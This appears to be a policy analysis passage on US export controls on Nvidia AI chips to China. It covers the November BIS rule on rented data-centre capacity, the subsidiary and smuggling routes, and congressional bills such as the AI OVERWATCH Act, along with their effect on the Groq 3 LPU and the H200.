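Until November, a Chinese company could legally rent American chips that it couldn't buy. TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* (2026) describes how Megaspeed and similar firms put billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips into data centres in Southeast Asia and sold the capacity to Chinese technology companies. The table uses $2 billion as an example and IFP's price of $530,000 for a server with eight B300s. Some of Megaspeed's chips may be older, so its real capacity could be quite different.

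A BIS rule on this practice took effect on 19 November. As Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026) explains, a supplier now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go into a data centre that gives Chinese-headquartered companies access to more than 12 million TPP in total. Networked sites that work as a single unit count as one data centre. The rule also covers chips already in place if their use changes, and gives existing data centres above the threshold 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Separately, BIS now requires licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for qualifying American companies.

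The threshold is equal to about 760 H200s, 200 B300s or 4.8 LPX racks. The 760 H200s could hold 95 copies of a trillion-parameter model at 8 bits. Four LPX racks could hold only half of one copy, but they could hold a model with about 230 billion parameters with room to spare. Because four racks are below the threshold, a data-centre company in western Europe could rent them to a Chinese customer without a licence under this part of the rule. The racks could run beside Vera Rubin, as Nvidia intended, but the TPP of the Rubin GPUs would also count towards the threshold, so the customer would get fewer LPUs. Even so, a Chinese company that only wants to try the technology may find it easier to rent a few racks abroad than to import them.

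BIS (2026) said in its press release that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed BIS to issue it. McGuire told The Wall Street Journal, as quoted by TechSpot, that this was unprecedented and showed that "Commerce resisted publishing this rule to the bitter end". He is a critic of the department, but the press release is unusual enough to support at least part of his interpretation. BIS would also decide whether to license the LPU, so if other agencies now have more influence over its policy, Nvidia can't assume that BIS would treat the chip as generously as it treated the H200.

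Another route was to buy chips through a foreign subsidiary. *Trump officials fear a loophole let Chinese firms buy Nvidia Blackwells* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports officials' concern that companies such as Alibaba could acquire servers with Nvidia's Blackwell chips (the generation that includes the B300) in countries such as Singapore and Malaysia. On 31 May 2026, BIS stated that exporters need a licence to supply any company with a Chinese parent, wherever that company is. Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* notes that this requirement dates from November 2023 and had never lapsed. The confusion arose because BIS announced in May 2025 that it wouldn't enforce parts of the AI Diffusion Rule. There is no reliable public count of the chips Chinese companies bought this way.

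Smuggling could be larger than any other route in the table, but IFP's number is very uncertain. It starts from an estimate by another think tank, the Center for a New American Security, that smugglers brought 140,000 AI chips into China in 2024. IFP treated these as H100s, which made them 4 percent of that year's American output, and assumed that smugglers would take the same share in 2026. Since American output was due to grow more than sevenfold, IFP's figure for smuggled chips rose from the equivalent of 37,000 B300s to 276,000. Smugglers may have found it hard to expand that quickly while governments were looking for them. If the amount had stayed at its 2024 level, the American lead in the smuggling scenario would have been about 25 times instead of 11.7.

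Beijing prefers domestic chips for inference, and they already provide much more computing capacity than a small batch of LPUs could. IFP was sceptical about their growth. It estimated that the United States and its partners had 35 to 38 times China's capacity for making advanced processors in 2025, after adjusting for quality, and about 170 to 180 times after also accounting for China's higher share of defective chips. It also noted that every Huawei AI chip investigators had taken apart by then contained foreign-made parts.

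If the November rule works, Chinese companies will lose much of their rented capacity. That would make a legal LPU more attractive than it was when the two news reports appeared, even to companies that would prefer GPUs. It could also make Washington less willing to allow LPU sales, since officials who have just restricted one source of computing power are unlikely to want to allow another.

### The bills before Congress

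Congress may soon take the decision away from BIS. In July the leaders of the Senate Armed Services Committee moved to add three export-control bills to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. The House Foreign Affairs Committee had already approved versions of all three with bipartisan support, according to an article republished by the Office of Senator Jim Banks (2026). Beijing called the move a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

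Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, first signalled his support for adding the chip measures to the defense bill on 3 December, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal writes that Scott's was the last approval the sponsors needed, and that House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include the measures. Congress had not published the final text by 4 December.

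The AI OVERWATCH Act matters most for the LPU. The U.S. Senate text from April sorts chips into two groups. "Covered" chips need a licence, and BIS must send Congress the application, the proposed licence and several certifications at least 30 days before approval. BIS must refuse every application to export "restricted" chips to China.

Like BIS, the senators counted DRAM bandwidth but not SRAM bandwidth. The LPU would be restricted anyway, because the restricted group includes any data-centre chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more that was first marketed after 1 January 2026. Nvidia first showed the Groq 3, which has a TPP of about 9,600, in March. The H200 is older and has a TPP below 21,000, so it would be covered but not restricted.

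This would settle the doubt over the availability date in the January rule. Senator Jim Banks's office says the bill writes the rule's existing controls into law. That is broadly true for the H200, apart from the extra steps in Congress. The bill would be much stricter on the LPU, because it would rule out a licence that is possible under the rule.

A weaker LPU might escape the ban. If the chip's area were more than 750 square millimetres, which is likely, and Nvidia cut the TPP to just under 2,400, the chip would fall outside the restricted group. The bill would still cover it, because its links carry 2.5 terabytes a second, above the limit of 1.1. Nvidia could slow the links too, but they allow many LPUs to work as one machine. BIS could also try to catch such a chip under a clause that covers products "functionally equivalent or substantially similar" to controlled ones. So the April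 text would stop the unchanged Groq 3 and discourage a weaker version, even though the text sets no limit on SRAM.

The final version may differ from the April text. Faisal describes it as a ban of at least 18 months on chips of "Blackwell calibre", with 30 days in which Congress could block licences for other advanced chips. The April text had no such time limit on its ban, and it gave Congress 30 days' notice but no special power to block a licence. If the negotiators kept the date of 1 January 2026, the LPU would be banned. If they replaced it with a performance limit near Blackwell's level, the LPU would be well below that limit and Nvidia could still apply for a licence. In June Mast proposed a House amendment, published by the House Rules Committee, with the same technical limits for covered chips as the Senate's, so at least those limits seem to have had support in both chambers.

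Both versions would also affect the H200. The April text would cancel existing licences and require BIS to deny new ones for all covered chips until two weeks after the administration sends Congress a national AI strategy. An LPU buyer that planned to use H200s for attention could then use only those already in China.

The other two bills would have less direct effects. The Chip Security Act would require exporters to protect advanced chips against diversion. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) points out that the version the House committee passed in March gives the Commerce Department up to a year to impose this requirement and accepts periodic inspections as an alternative to electronic location checks. Inspectors could count LPX racks fairly easily. The MATCH Act would restrict China's access to foreign chipmaking equipment and to servicing for the machines it already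 has. *Senate NDAA Takes Major Step to Strengthen AI Chip Export Controls*, written by Rocco for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, supports all three bills. IFP considers equipment controls the best way to preserve the American lead in the long term.

If Congress passes an 18-month ban in December that includes the LPU, Nvidia could not sell the Groq 3 in China before the middle of 2028. By then, on Nvidia's schedule, the LP35 will have replaced it and the LP40 will be due.
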